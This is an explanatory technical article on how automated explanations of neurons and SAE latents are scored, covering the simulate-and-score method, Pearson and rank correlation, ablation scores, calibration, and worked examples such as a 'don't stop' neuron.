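# Correlation Scoring and Ablation Scoring for Explanations of Neurons

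## What an explanation of a neuron claims and how it is tested

An artificial neural network computes its output with many small units called neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs a single number, its activation, and the neuron fires when that number is high. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each of its neurons has one activation for every token. Training, rather than an engineer's choice, determines what each neuron responds to, so engineers are left with a large set of unlabeled numbers.

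An explanation of a neuron is a short text, such as "days of the week" or "words for colours", that describes the inputs on which the neuron fires. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, want these explanations because a model's outputs may not show how the model arrived at them. OpenAI mentions biased heuristics and deception as things that would be hard to detect from outputs alone. Traditionally, people wrote the explanations by hand after looking through the inputs that made a neuron fire. Modern networks have too many neurons for that, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives as the reason for automated methods, in which one language model explains another's neurons.

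A plausible explanation can still be wrong. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the neuron fires at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop". Someone who looked only at the excerpts on which it fires most strongly would see "stop" in all of them, and might well explain the neuron as firing on "the word 'stop'". That explanation wrongly predicts that the neuron fires on "bus stop", yet an explanation of this kind received a high score.

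### Explain, simulate, score

The score comes from a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023. It involves three models. The subject model is the network whose neurons the researchers want to explain, here GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer writes an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator uses it to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

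The team first ran a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then gave the explainer the excerpts with the highest activations. Sources differ on the numbers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, all from the model's training data, with the top five given to the explainer. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes from the Bau Lab, reports 50,000 examples and the top 20. It adds that the team had found strongly activating text more effective than random text.

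The explainer receives each excerpt as a list with one token and its activation on every line. *大语言模型的解释*, an unsigned Chinese digest that quotes the paper's description of its method, gives the details. The team rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the highest value ever observed for that neuron and 0 for negative values. The prompt also contained a few solved examples with explanations by the researchers. In one, the excerpt is a sentence about the sense of togetherness in a town. The neuron's activation is 3 on "together", 7 on "ness", 1 on "town" and 0 on everything else, and the researchers' explanation is that the neuron finds phrases related to community.

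In the second step the simulator receives the explanation together with new text, but no activations. Its task is to suppose that the explanation is accurate and complete, and to predict on that basis how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The simulator does not simply name a number. For each token the team looked at the probability $p(k)$ that the simulator assigned to each possible answer $k$ from 0 to 10 and took the average that these probabilities imply:

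$$\text{simulated activation} = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \cdot p(k)$$

If the simulator assigned a probability of 0.7 to the answer 8 and 0.3 to the answer 6, the simulated activation would be 7.4. Predicting one token at a time was slow, so the team arranged the prompt so that a single pass through the simulator predicted activations for all the tokens of an excerpt. The method requires access to the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as a simulator because OpenAI's public interface did not provide these probabilities, so they used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

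In the last step, Bills and colleagues compared the simulated activations with the real ones in two ways. The correlation score measures how closely the simulated activations rise and fall with the real ones, from about 0 for an explanation unrelated to the neuron to 1 for a perfect match. The ablation score measures how well the subject model's output is preserved when the simulated activations replace the real ones inside the network. Ablation scores take a lot of computation, so most of the results in the study are correlation scores.

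The three steps can also be applied to units other than neurons and inputs other than text. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the unit can be anything that turns an input into one number. Researchers have since scored explanations of units in image models and of SAE latents. SAE latents are the units of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many rarely active units.

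### What the 2023 study found

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, and OpenAI published an explanation and a score for every one. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that, "according to GPT‑4", the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most strongly. OpenAI also acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. That average comes from a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, which gives higher scores than random excerpts alone.

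A low score has several possible causes, and the score alone is not enough to tell which one applies. The neuron may respond to too many unrelated things for a short text to describe, the explainer may have missed a describable pattern, or the simulator may have made wrong predictions from a good explanation. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the explainer contributes to low scores. They kept the neurons and the simulator fixed and changed only the layout of the explainer's prompt. The original layout put a number beside every token, while the new one gave the plain excerpt followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the new layout raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as explainer, the layout made no significant difference, and the average stayed near 0.12.

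Better prompting helped a weak explainer somewhat but left most of the neurons unexplained. OpenAI found that more capable explainers scored higher on average, that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that the technique worked worse on larger subject models. These results come from 2023 models. A stronger explainer might well raise the scores, but it could not find an accurate short description of a neuron if none exists.

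### Three claims about one neuron

Suppose a neuron fires on full stops. A researcher who notices this may make three different claims about it.

An explanation of a neuron can be a claim about which inputs make it fire, for example that it fires only on full stops. Oikarinen and colleagues call explanations of this kind input-based and find that most explanations are of this kind. By their definition, an input-based explanation is meant to be a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an input to the neuron's activation.

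A claim about why the neuron fires concerns the computation in the earlier layers that produces the activation. The neuron might depend on the full stop itself, or on some other cue that happens to accompany full stops in ordinary prose but is missing from, say, computer code or a list of prices. In either case, the neuron would get the explanation "full stops" and the same high score on ordinary prose. OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations describe a correlation, not the mechanism, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on text unlike the text used to produce it.

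The researcher may also want to claim that the neuron's firing has a particular effect on the output. An explanation can successfully describe when a neuron fires without settling this question. In OpenAI's example, the full-stop neuron could be indicating that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. The inputs and activations are the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses.

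A short text can describe some units only by their effect on the output. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for explaining SAE latents, describes a latent that fires on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. The explainer could make little of the latent from its inputs alone. The latent's effect was easy to describe, because it most raised the probability of "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. "This latent promotes female pronouns" is a good explanation, but a simulator can hardly use it to predict activations, because it would first have to work out where in a text the subject model would be promoting a female pronoun.

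Correlation scoring and ablation scoring both test the claim about inputs. The correlation score never involves the output. The ablation score does, but the numbers put into the network are still predictions of when the neuron fires, and the change in the output measures how much the errors in those predictions matter to the subject model. A high ablation score for "full stops" would not help decide between capital letters and sentence counting, which requires a different kind of experiment.

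### Faithful explanations, precision and recall

An explanation is faithful when it is true of the neuron itself, including on inputs that the score did not sample. Huang and colleagues turn this into a strict standard for claims about inputs: the neuron should fire on all and only the inputs that the explanation describes. An explanation can miss this standard in two directions, and each has its own measure. Let $C$ be the set of inputs that the explanation covers and $F$ the set of inputs on which the neuron fires. Then

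$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|F|}$$

An explanation's precision is the share of the inputs it covers that make the neuron fire. Its recall is the share of the neuron's firing that it covers.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their imaginary neuron fires on pets, the first three images. The table gives the results for four candidate explanations, together with intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of images in both sets by the number in at least one.

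| Explanation | Images covered | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" is too narrow but still has perfect precision, because the neuron fires on every dog. "Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, because every image on which the neuron fires shows an animal. Only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall, so it scores highest on IoU, which combines the two in one number.

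Oikarinen and colleagues write that perhaps the most common way to check an explanation is to show human raters the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. They prove that this method measures only recall. In the example, raters who saw the two dogs and the cat would approve "animal" as readily as "pet".

The same choice arises in text with the "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI discusses a version that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is like "animal", with high recall and low precision. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is like "dog", because it is right wherever it applies but misses every "won't stop".

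Activations vary in strength, so calculating precision and recall requires first choosing a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. Huang and colleagues set it at zero, while Oikarinen and colleagues, when they formalise the raters' method, count only a top percentile of activations. Either way, precision and recall ignore how strongly the neuron fires, which the correlation score takes into account.

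Somebody must also decide what the explanation covers, because ordinary language can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues discuss the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves. In simulation, the simulator's interpretation is used in place of a careful human's, so the result depends partly on the simulator. EleutherAI found a similar dependence with two of its own scores that need less compute, in which a model judges whole excerpts or marked tokens. Changing the size of the judging model changed the score of the same explanation.

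## Computing a correlation score

Researchers compute a correlation score on inputs that the explainer has not seen. They pool the real activations into one list and the simulated activations into another, in the same order, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

### Held-out inputs

The explainer sees only a small sample of the neuron's activations, which may be unrepresentative. Suppose a neuron fires on imperative verbs, and most of the excerpts given to the explainer happen to come from recipes. The explainer may then write "cooking instructions". On those excerpts the mistake would lower the score only slightly, because nearly all their imperatives are cooking instructions, but the explanation would fail to predict activations on other imperatives in new text. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want the data used to score an explanation to be separate from the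 data used to write it.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) extended simulation from language models to image models. They fit their explanations on 70% of the images, kept 10% for validation and computed scores on the remaining 20%. They report that Bills and colleagues, working with language models, simulated each neuron on five to ten new excerpts.

### One number per token

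Researchers list the excerpt's tokens in the prompt with the word "unknown" after each. They can then get the simulator's probabilities for the answers 0 to 10 in one pass, by reading the probability it assigns to each number in the position of each "unknown".

A language model also gives some probability to continuations that are not numbers from 0 to 10. The calculation drops these and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If the simulator assigned 0.6 to the answer 0, 0.2 to the answer 8 and 0.2 to invalid answers, the rescaled probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25. The simulated activation would be $0.75 \cdot 0 + 0.25 \cdot 8 = 2$. Taking only the most likely answer would give 0 and ignore the probability that the simulator assigned to a strong activation.

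Predicting the activation on every token is expensive. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that simulation with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would cost about $4,700 per million SAE latents, compared with about $125 for either of its own two scores. The average of those two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so they are only a rough substitute for it.

### One number per image

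Oikarinen and Weng use a different kind of simulator for images. SigLIP is a model that turns an image $x$ and a text $c$ into two vectors, $E_I(x)$ and $E_T(c)$, whose product is larger the better the text fits the image. Oikarinen and Weng convert this product into the probability that the image shows the concept:

$$P(c \mid x) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,(E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x) + \beta)\big)$$

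The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng use the same constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every concept and choose them so that the probabilities match the labels of a large public image collection as closely as possible. Each concept gets its own probability, and the probabilities need not add up to 1, because most images contain several concepts.

For an explanation that consists of a single text, such as "dog", the simulated activation is simply the probability that the image shows a dog. Oikarinen and Weng also allow explanations with several weighted concepts, for which the simulated activation is a weighted sum:

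$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

One of their explanations begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". For an image with probabilities of 0.1 for snowmobile, 0.9 for ski and close to 0 for sled, these three terms would add up to about 2.6.

The real activation also has to be one number per image. Many units in image models are channels, which output a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Oikarinen and Weng take the mean of the grid.

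### Pearson's r

Let $a_i$ be the real activation on the $i$-th token or image and $s_i$ the simulated one, for $n$ tokens or images in all. The correlation score is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{(s_i - \bar s)}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the means of the two lists, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ are their standard deviations. Each fraction is a standardised activation, meaning the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations. The product is positive when both activations are above their means or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below.

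The lists combine the tokens of all held-out excerpts. Scoring each excerpt separately and averaging would fail on excerpts in which the neuron never fires. The real activations there are all the same, so $\sigma_a$ is 0 and $r$ is undefined. For the same reason, an explanation that leads the simulator to predict the same value for every token has no correlation score.

The score does not depend on the scale or offset of the simulated activations. If every $s_i$ becomes $c\,s_i + d$, with $c$ positive, subtracting the mean removes $d$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $c$. Researchers can therefore compare answers from 0 to 10, or probabilities from 0 to 1, directly with activations on any scale. However, predictions ten times too small score as well as predictions of the right size. This does not matter for a description of when a neuron fires, but it matters once the predictions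 go into the network, which is why ablation scoring needs calibration.

The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that the simulated activations account for after being scaled and shifted to fit best. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.5 to 25%.

### A neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't"

Suppose a 100-token text contains "stop" four times, twice after "don't". The neuron's activation is 10 on the two "stop" tokens that follow "don't" and 0 on the other 98. Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts 10 on all four "stop" tokens and 0 elsewhere.

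The mean real activation is $20/100 = 0.2$ and the mean simulated activation is $40/100 = 0.4$. The variance of a list is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean, so

$$\sigma_a = \sqrt{2 - 0.04} = 1.40, \qquad \sigma_s = \sqrt{4 - 0.16} \approx 1.96$$

On a token where the neuron fires, the standardised real activation is $(10 - 0.2)/1.40 = 7$. The table gives the standardised values for every kind of token and the sum of their products.

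| Tokens | Number | Real, standardised | Simulated, standardised | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 2 | 7.00 | 4.90 | 68.6 |
| other "stop" | 2 | −0.14 | 4.90 | −1.4 |
| all other tokens | 96 | −0.14 | −0.20 | 2.8 |

The products add up to 70.0, and dividing by 100 gives $r = 0.70$. Almost all of the total comes from the two tokens on which the neuron fires, which contribute 68.6. With a perfect explanation, the standardised simulated activation on those tokens would be 7, and they would contribute 98. The two wrong predictions subtract only 1.4 directly. They lower the score mainly by increasing $\sigma_s$, which reduces the standardised value of the correct predictions from 7 to 4.9.

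Now suppose that the explanation is too narrow. One of the two phrases is "please don't stop", and the explanation is "the word 'stop' after 'please don't'". The simulator predicts 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99. The mean simulated activation is 0.1, and $\sigma_s = \sqrt{1 - 0.01} \approx 0.995$. The average product of the two lists before standardising is $100/100 = 1$, so

$$r = \frac{1 - 0.2 \cdot 0.1}{1.40 \cdot 0.995} \approx 0.70$$

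The two explanations get the same correlation score to two decimal places, although one is wrong about half the tokens it covers and the other misses half the neuron's firing.

A lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation on each token and ignores the context would also get 0.70. Atkinson and Feucht mention that Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with such a table. In this text, the table would predict 5 on every "stop" and 0 elsewhere. These predictions are half the size of those from the explanation "the word 'stop'", so the correlation is the same.

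### The square root of precision times recall

The two scores agree because of a general rule about neurons that fire rarely and at a single strength. Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which the neuron fires, $q$ the share that the explanation covers, and $t$ the share in both groups. Since scale does not affect $r$, both kinds of activation can be set to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The means are then $p$ and $q$, the variances are $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$, and the mean product is $t$. This gives the exact formula

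$$r = \frac{t - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

When firing and coverage are both rare, $1-p$ and $1-q$ are close to 1. The term $pq$, which is the overlap to be expected by chance, is much smaller than $t$ for any explanation that is reasonably good. Dropping these small corrections leaves

$$r \approx \frac{t}{\sqrt{pq}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{q}\cdot\frac{t}{p}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

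because $t/q$ is the precision and $t/p$ the recall. The next table applies the rule to several explanations of the same neuron.

| Tokens covered | Of these, neuron fires on | Precision | Recall | Square-root rule | Exact $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

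The approximation gets worse as the explanation covers more tokens, and it fails for neurons that fire often. If a neuron fires on 50 of 100 tokens and the explanation covers 90, including all 50, the approximation gives 0.75. The exact correlation is 0.33, because an explanation that covers nearly every token would include most of the firing by chance.

Precision and recall enter the rule in the same way, so the formula penalizes the narrow explanation no more than the broad one. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, on the grounds that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation, which is 0.70 in the example. A bias toward recall arises when the text contains too few of the tokens that would show that an explanation is too broad. If "stop" appeared only after "don't" in the 100 tokens, "the word 'stop'" would score 1. How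 often such counterexamples appear depends on how researchers choose the inputs.

The square root also makes the score fairly lenient. An explanation with perfect recall scores 0.8 with a precision of 0.64, so it can be wrong about more than a third of the tokens it covers. Other ways of combining precision and recall are stricter. "The word 'stop'" scores 0.67 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 0.5 on intersection over union.

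Although the correlation score is lenient, it still falls when an explanation is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics for this property. In one test, they took the correct labels for a concept and set each to 0 with a probability of one half, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other, they added labels to imitate one that is too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. By the square-root rule, deleting half the labels of a perfect explanation for a rarely firing neuron lowers $r$ from 1 to about 0.71. Pearson correlation, F1, intersection over union and two other metrics passed both tests, and the other 13 failed at least one. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes them may still be unreliable.

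### Weak activations and rank correlation

Real neurons fire at many strengths, and the strong activations dominate the score. The formula multiplies distances from the mean, so a token far above the mean counts for much more than one slightly above it. In the "stop" example, 2% of the tokens account for 98% of the variance in the real activations.

Suppose the neuron also has an activation of 1 on ten other tokens, such as "quit" and "halt", and the explanation covers only the two strong activations. If every activation above zero counts as firing, the explanation's recall is $2/12$, or 0.17. The correlation score is still 0.98. This is a fault only if the weak activations matter to the network, which the correlation score does not measure.

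Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, gives weak activations more influence. It replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, giving tied values their average position, and then computes Pearson's $r$ on the positions. The survey by Oikarinen and colleagues lists two Anthropic studies of SAE latents that use this variant. One is the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes that study's method as similar to that of Bills and colleagues.

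For the neuron with ten weak activations, the rank correlation is 0.43 instead of 0.98. When the real and simulated activations each take only two values, as in the original "stop" example, the two correlations are equal.

Rank correlation has its own weakness when a neuron rarely fires. A simulator that averages over probabilities seldom outputs exactly 0, so it might predict 0.02 for one token and 0.05 for another when the neuron fires on neither. Suppose the simulator predicts the two strong activations in the original example correctly but gives each of the other 98 tokens a slightly different value. Pearson's $r$ stays close to 1, but the rank correlation falls to 0.24 because the order of those 98 tiny values counts as error.

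### What researchers use the score for

Some researchers use the correlation score to compare whole networks. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers More Interpretability, Less Sparsity*, tested whether neurons become easier to explain when the network is forced to work with only a few of its units at a time during training. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o mini explain and simulate every neuron. The average score was 0.46 in the model trained this way and 0.41 in an ordinary one.

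For neurons with rare, on-off firing, a score of 0.46 would correspond to perfect recall with a precision of about 0.21, and 0.41 to a precision of about 0.17. The improvement is small, and it comes from a single modified model because scoring more models would have cost too much. The comparison also requires the same explainer and simulator for both networks, since a change in either could shift the average.

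Researchers can also optimise for the score. Bills and colleagues searched for high-scoring directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. Like a neuron, a direction outputs one number per token. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team started with random weights and had the explainer describe the resulting direction. The team then adjusted the weights to raise the correlation while holding the simulated activations fixed, and repeated the process. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the directions reached an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the individual neurons. The researchers adjusted each direction to fit its explanation, so the result does not mean that the original neurons became easier to explain.

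*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) keeps the neuron fixed and optimises the explanation. The system is meant for neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns, so it writes a separate explanation for each pattern and improves each one in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model is given the earlier explanations with their scores and proposes eight new candidates, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with extra training for this task. Across four layers in each of three subject models, the refinement raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B.

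Liu and colleagues measure faithfulness by Pearson's $r$ on held-out text. This is a narrower test than whether an explanation is true of the neuron on inputs outside the sample. Separating the data also matters more when selection is repeated. Picking the best of eight candidates five times favours those that happen to suit the text used for selection, so a fair final score needs text that played no part in the choice. Oikarinen and Weng's division of the data into three sets allows this.

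Human raters can replace the simulator. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) estimates correlation scores for image models from crowdsourced judgements, with a budget of about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation. This pays for three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. The expected error in the correlation is about 25%, or about 20% when the calculation combines the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimates. With errors of that size, a single pair of scores could not establish a difference as small as the one between 0.41 and 0.46, although an average over many neurons might.

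## Computing an ablation score

Researchers compute the ablation score of an explanation in four steps:

1. They calibrate the simulated activations, which puts them on the scale of the real ones.
2. They run the subject model on held-out inputs and replace the neuron's activation on every token or image with the calibrated prediction.
3. They run the model on the same inputs with mean ablation, so that the neuron outputs its average activation everywhere.
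4. They compare the outputs of both runs with the output of the untouched model.

The layers before the neuron compute the same values in every run. The later layers process the inserted value as usual, so an error in it can spread. In a language model, an error on one token can also affect predictions for later tokens, because attention layers carry information forward through the text.

The baseline is mean ablation, in which the neuron always outputs its average and so gives the later layers no information about the input. By this measure, an explanation is useful only if its predictions preserve the model's output better than that constant does.

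### The formula for language models

At each position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Bills and colleagues compare two such distributions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions and $M = (P+Q)/2$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac12 \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac12 \sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

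where $k$ runs over the possible next tokens. The JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when every token that is possible under one distribution is impossible under the other.

Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each. Inserting the simulated activation changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a JSD of 0.005 from the original. Mean ablation changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a JSD of 0.102. Mean ablation shifts the probabilities four times as far, but its JSD is 20 times as large. For small changes, the JSD grows roughly with the square of the change in the probabilities, so a few large errors can outweigh many small ones.

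Atkinson and Feucht give the full formula from the 2023 study as

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

$m(x)$ is the unmodified model's output distributions on the text $x$. The activations of the neuron $n$ are replaced with the simulated activations $s(x)$ in the numerator and with the neuron's mean activation $\mu$ in the denominator. AvgJSD is the average divergence over the positions in a text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. If the data consisted only of the position in the example, the score would be $1 - 0.005/0.102 = 0.95$.

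Averaging over positions before dividing gives little weight to positions where mean ablation changes almost nothing. If each position were scored separately, the ratio at those positions could be arbitrarily large, which would make their scores unstable.

### The formula for image classifiers

An image classifier outputs one probability distribution per image, over classes such as "husky" and "snowmobile". Oikarinen and Weng keep the structure of the formula but measure the change in output by the cross-entropy loss $L$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.8 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Their score is

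$$1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)} \big|L(f_{k\leftarrow s}(x), y) - L(f(x), y)\big|}{\sum_{(x,y)} \big|L(f_{k\leftarrow \mu}(x), y) - L(f(x), y)\big|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the untouched classifier's output on image $x$, $y$ is the correct class, and $f_{k\leftarrow s}$ and $f_{k\leftarrow\mu}$ are the classifier with the calibrated prediction or the mean in place of the activation of neuron $k$.

Without the absolute values, an image on which the loss rises by 0.1 would cancel one on which it falls by 0.1. Taking absolute values also counts an improvement as an error. Inserted values sometimes improve a network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) replaced the activations of 433 neurons in a small network with the values of a simple polynomial, and the loss fell by 77%. An ablation score should penalise such a change, because the aim is to reproduce what the neuron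 does, including its mistakes.

Oikarinen and Weng consider cross-entropy the more relevant measure for classification. Cross-entropy requires labelled images, and it does not depend on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If the probability of "husky" stays at 0.6 while 0.3 moves from "wolf" to "sled", the loss on a picture of a husky is unchanged, but the JSD between the two outputs is greater than zero.

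Image models pose another problem because a channel outputs a grid of activations, but the simulator predicts only one number. Oikarinen and Weng avoid this by scoring the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The network averages each channel's grid immediately after that layer, so replacing the average instead of the whole grid loses nothing. In earlier layers, even a perfect prediction of the average would leave out where in the image the channel was active.

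### Scores of 1, 0 and below

A score of 1 means that the output is the same as the untouched model's. The simulated activations can still contain errors, as long as those errors don't affect the output. A score of 0 means that the simulated activations change the output as much as mean ablation does. A score between 0 and 1 is the fraction of mean ablation's change that the simulated activations avoid.

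A score is negative when the predictions change the model's output more than the constant does, for example because the simulator confidently predicts strong activations in the wrong places. Scores have no lower limit, so a few very negative ones can dominate an average over many neurons.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced many neurons at once. They approximated one layer of a language model with a wider network of rarely active neurons, generated an explanation for each neuron, and used a simulator to predict all the activations from the explanations. The model's loss rose about as much as it did when they replaced the wider network's whole output with zeros. If the baseline were zeros instead of means, the explanations together would score about 0. Individual explanations may be better than this score suggests, because errors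 accumulate when a simulator replaces all the neurons.

### Calibration

A simulator for language models predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, while a real neuron may vary between 0 and 0.5 or between −3 and 40. Calibration multiplies every simulated activation by a slope $c$ and adds an intercept $d$. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Bills and colleagues calculated both from a closed formula:

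$$c = r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}, \qquad d = \bar a - c\,\bar s$$

These are the slope and intercept of an ordinary least-squares regression of the real activations on the simulated ones. They minimize the total squared error on the data used for the fit. The intercept makes the average prediction equal to the average real activation.

The ratio of standard deviations adjusts the units, and the factor $r$ moves the predictions closer to the mean when the explanation is poor. If $r$ is 0, every calibrated prediction equals the mean, and the ablation score is 0. If $r$ is negative, so is the slope, and calibration reverses the order of the predictions. An explanation that is the opposite of the truth could then get a positive ablation score, which is a good reason to check the sign of the slope.

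In the "stop" example, the neuron's activation is 10 on two of the four "stop" tokens, and the explanation "the word 'stop'" leads the simulator to predict 10 on all four. The closed formula gives

$$c = 0.70 \cdot \frac{1.40}{1.96} = 0.5, \qquad d = 0.2 - 0.5 \cdot 0.4 = 0$$

The calibrated predictions are therefore 5 on the four "stop" tokens and 0 on the other 96. This is sensible because the explanation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of "stop", and 5 is their average activation.

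To turn these predictions into a score without a real network, assume that the output change on each token is proportional to the squared error in the activation, and that the subject model is equally sensitive on every token. The calibrated predictions are wrong by 5 on four tokens, a total squared error of $4 \cdot 25 = 100$. Mean ablation inserts 0.2 everywhere, for a total of $2 \cdot 9.8^2 + 98 \cdot 0.2^2 = 196$. The score is

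$$1 - \frac{100}{196} = 0.49$$

The next table shows what would happen with predictions on other scales. The correlation score is 0.70 in every row.

| Prediction on each "stop" | Total squared error | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 0.16 |
| 5 (calibrated) | 100 | 0.49 |
| 10 (uncalibrated) | 200 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 1,000 | −4.10 |

Without calibration, a reasonable explanation would score slightly worse than the constant. The narrow explanation, "the word 'stop' after 'please don't'", also scores 0.49 after calibration, so under these assumptions the ablation score does not distinguish it from the broad one either.

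Oikarinen and Weng searched for the slope and intercept that maximise the ablation score, rather than those that minimise the squared error in the activations. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whichever direction improves the result. They ran the search on the validation images and computed the final score on the test images.

Their appendix compares the two calibration methods on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Optimisation raised the average score for each of the five ways of generating explanations by 15% to 49%. The best score rose from 0.0602 to 0.0727. The ranking of the five did not change, so the closed formula would have led to the same conclusion about which was best.

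Optimisation can also raise a score for a reason unrelated to the explanation. For small errors, the absolute change in cross-entropy is roughly proportional to the error, not its square. In the "stop" example, mean ablation then causes a total change of $2 \cdot 9.8 + 98 \cdot 0.2 = 39.2$, while replacing every activation with 0 causes a change of only 20. A search could set both the slope and the intercept to 0, which ignores the explanation, and still score $1 - 20/39.2 = 0.49$.

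This effect must have been small in Oikarinen and Weng's experiment. Their search could have chosen a constant for any neuron, so if it worked well, constants alone would have averaged no more than about 0.0137, the lowest of the five averages. The effect could be larger for neurons that fire rarely. Researchers can measure it by optimising a constant without any explanation and scoring that constant too.

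### Neurons that hardly affect the output

The denominator of the ablation score is the change caused by mean ablation. When a neuron hardly affects the output, the denominator is close to 0 and the score becomes unstable. For example, a numerator of 0.00003 and a denominator of 0.00001 give a score of −2, although neither change would matter to anyone using the model.

Oikarinen and Weng found that every neuron in the last block of ViT-L/16, an image model, was dead, meaning that its activation stayed below 0.01 on all the images. They could delete the block without affecting the classifier's accuracy. In two related models, 5% to 7% of the neurons they examined were dead. If a neuron outputs exactly 0 on every input, mean ablation changes nothing and the ablation score is 0 divided by 0.

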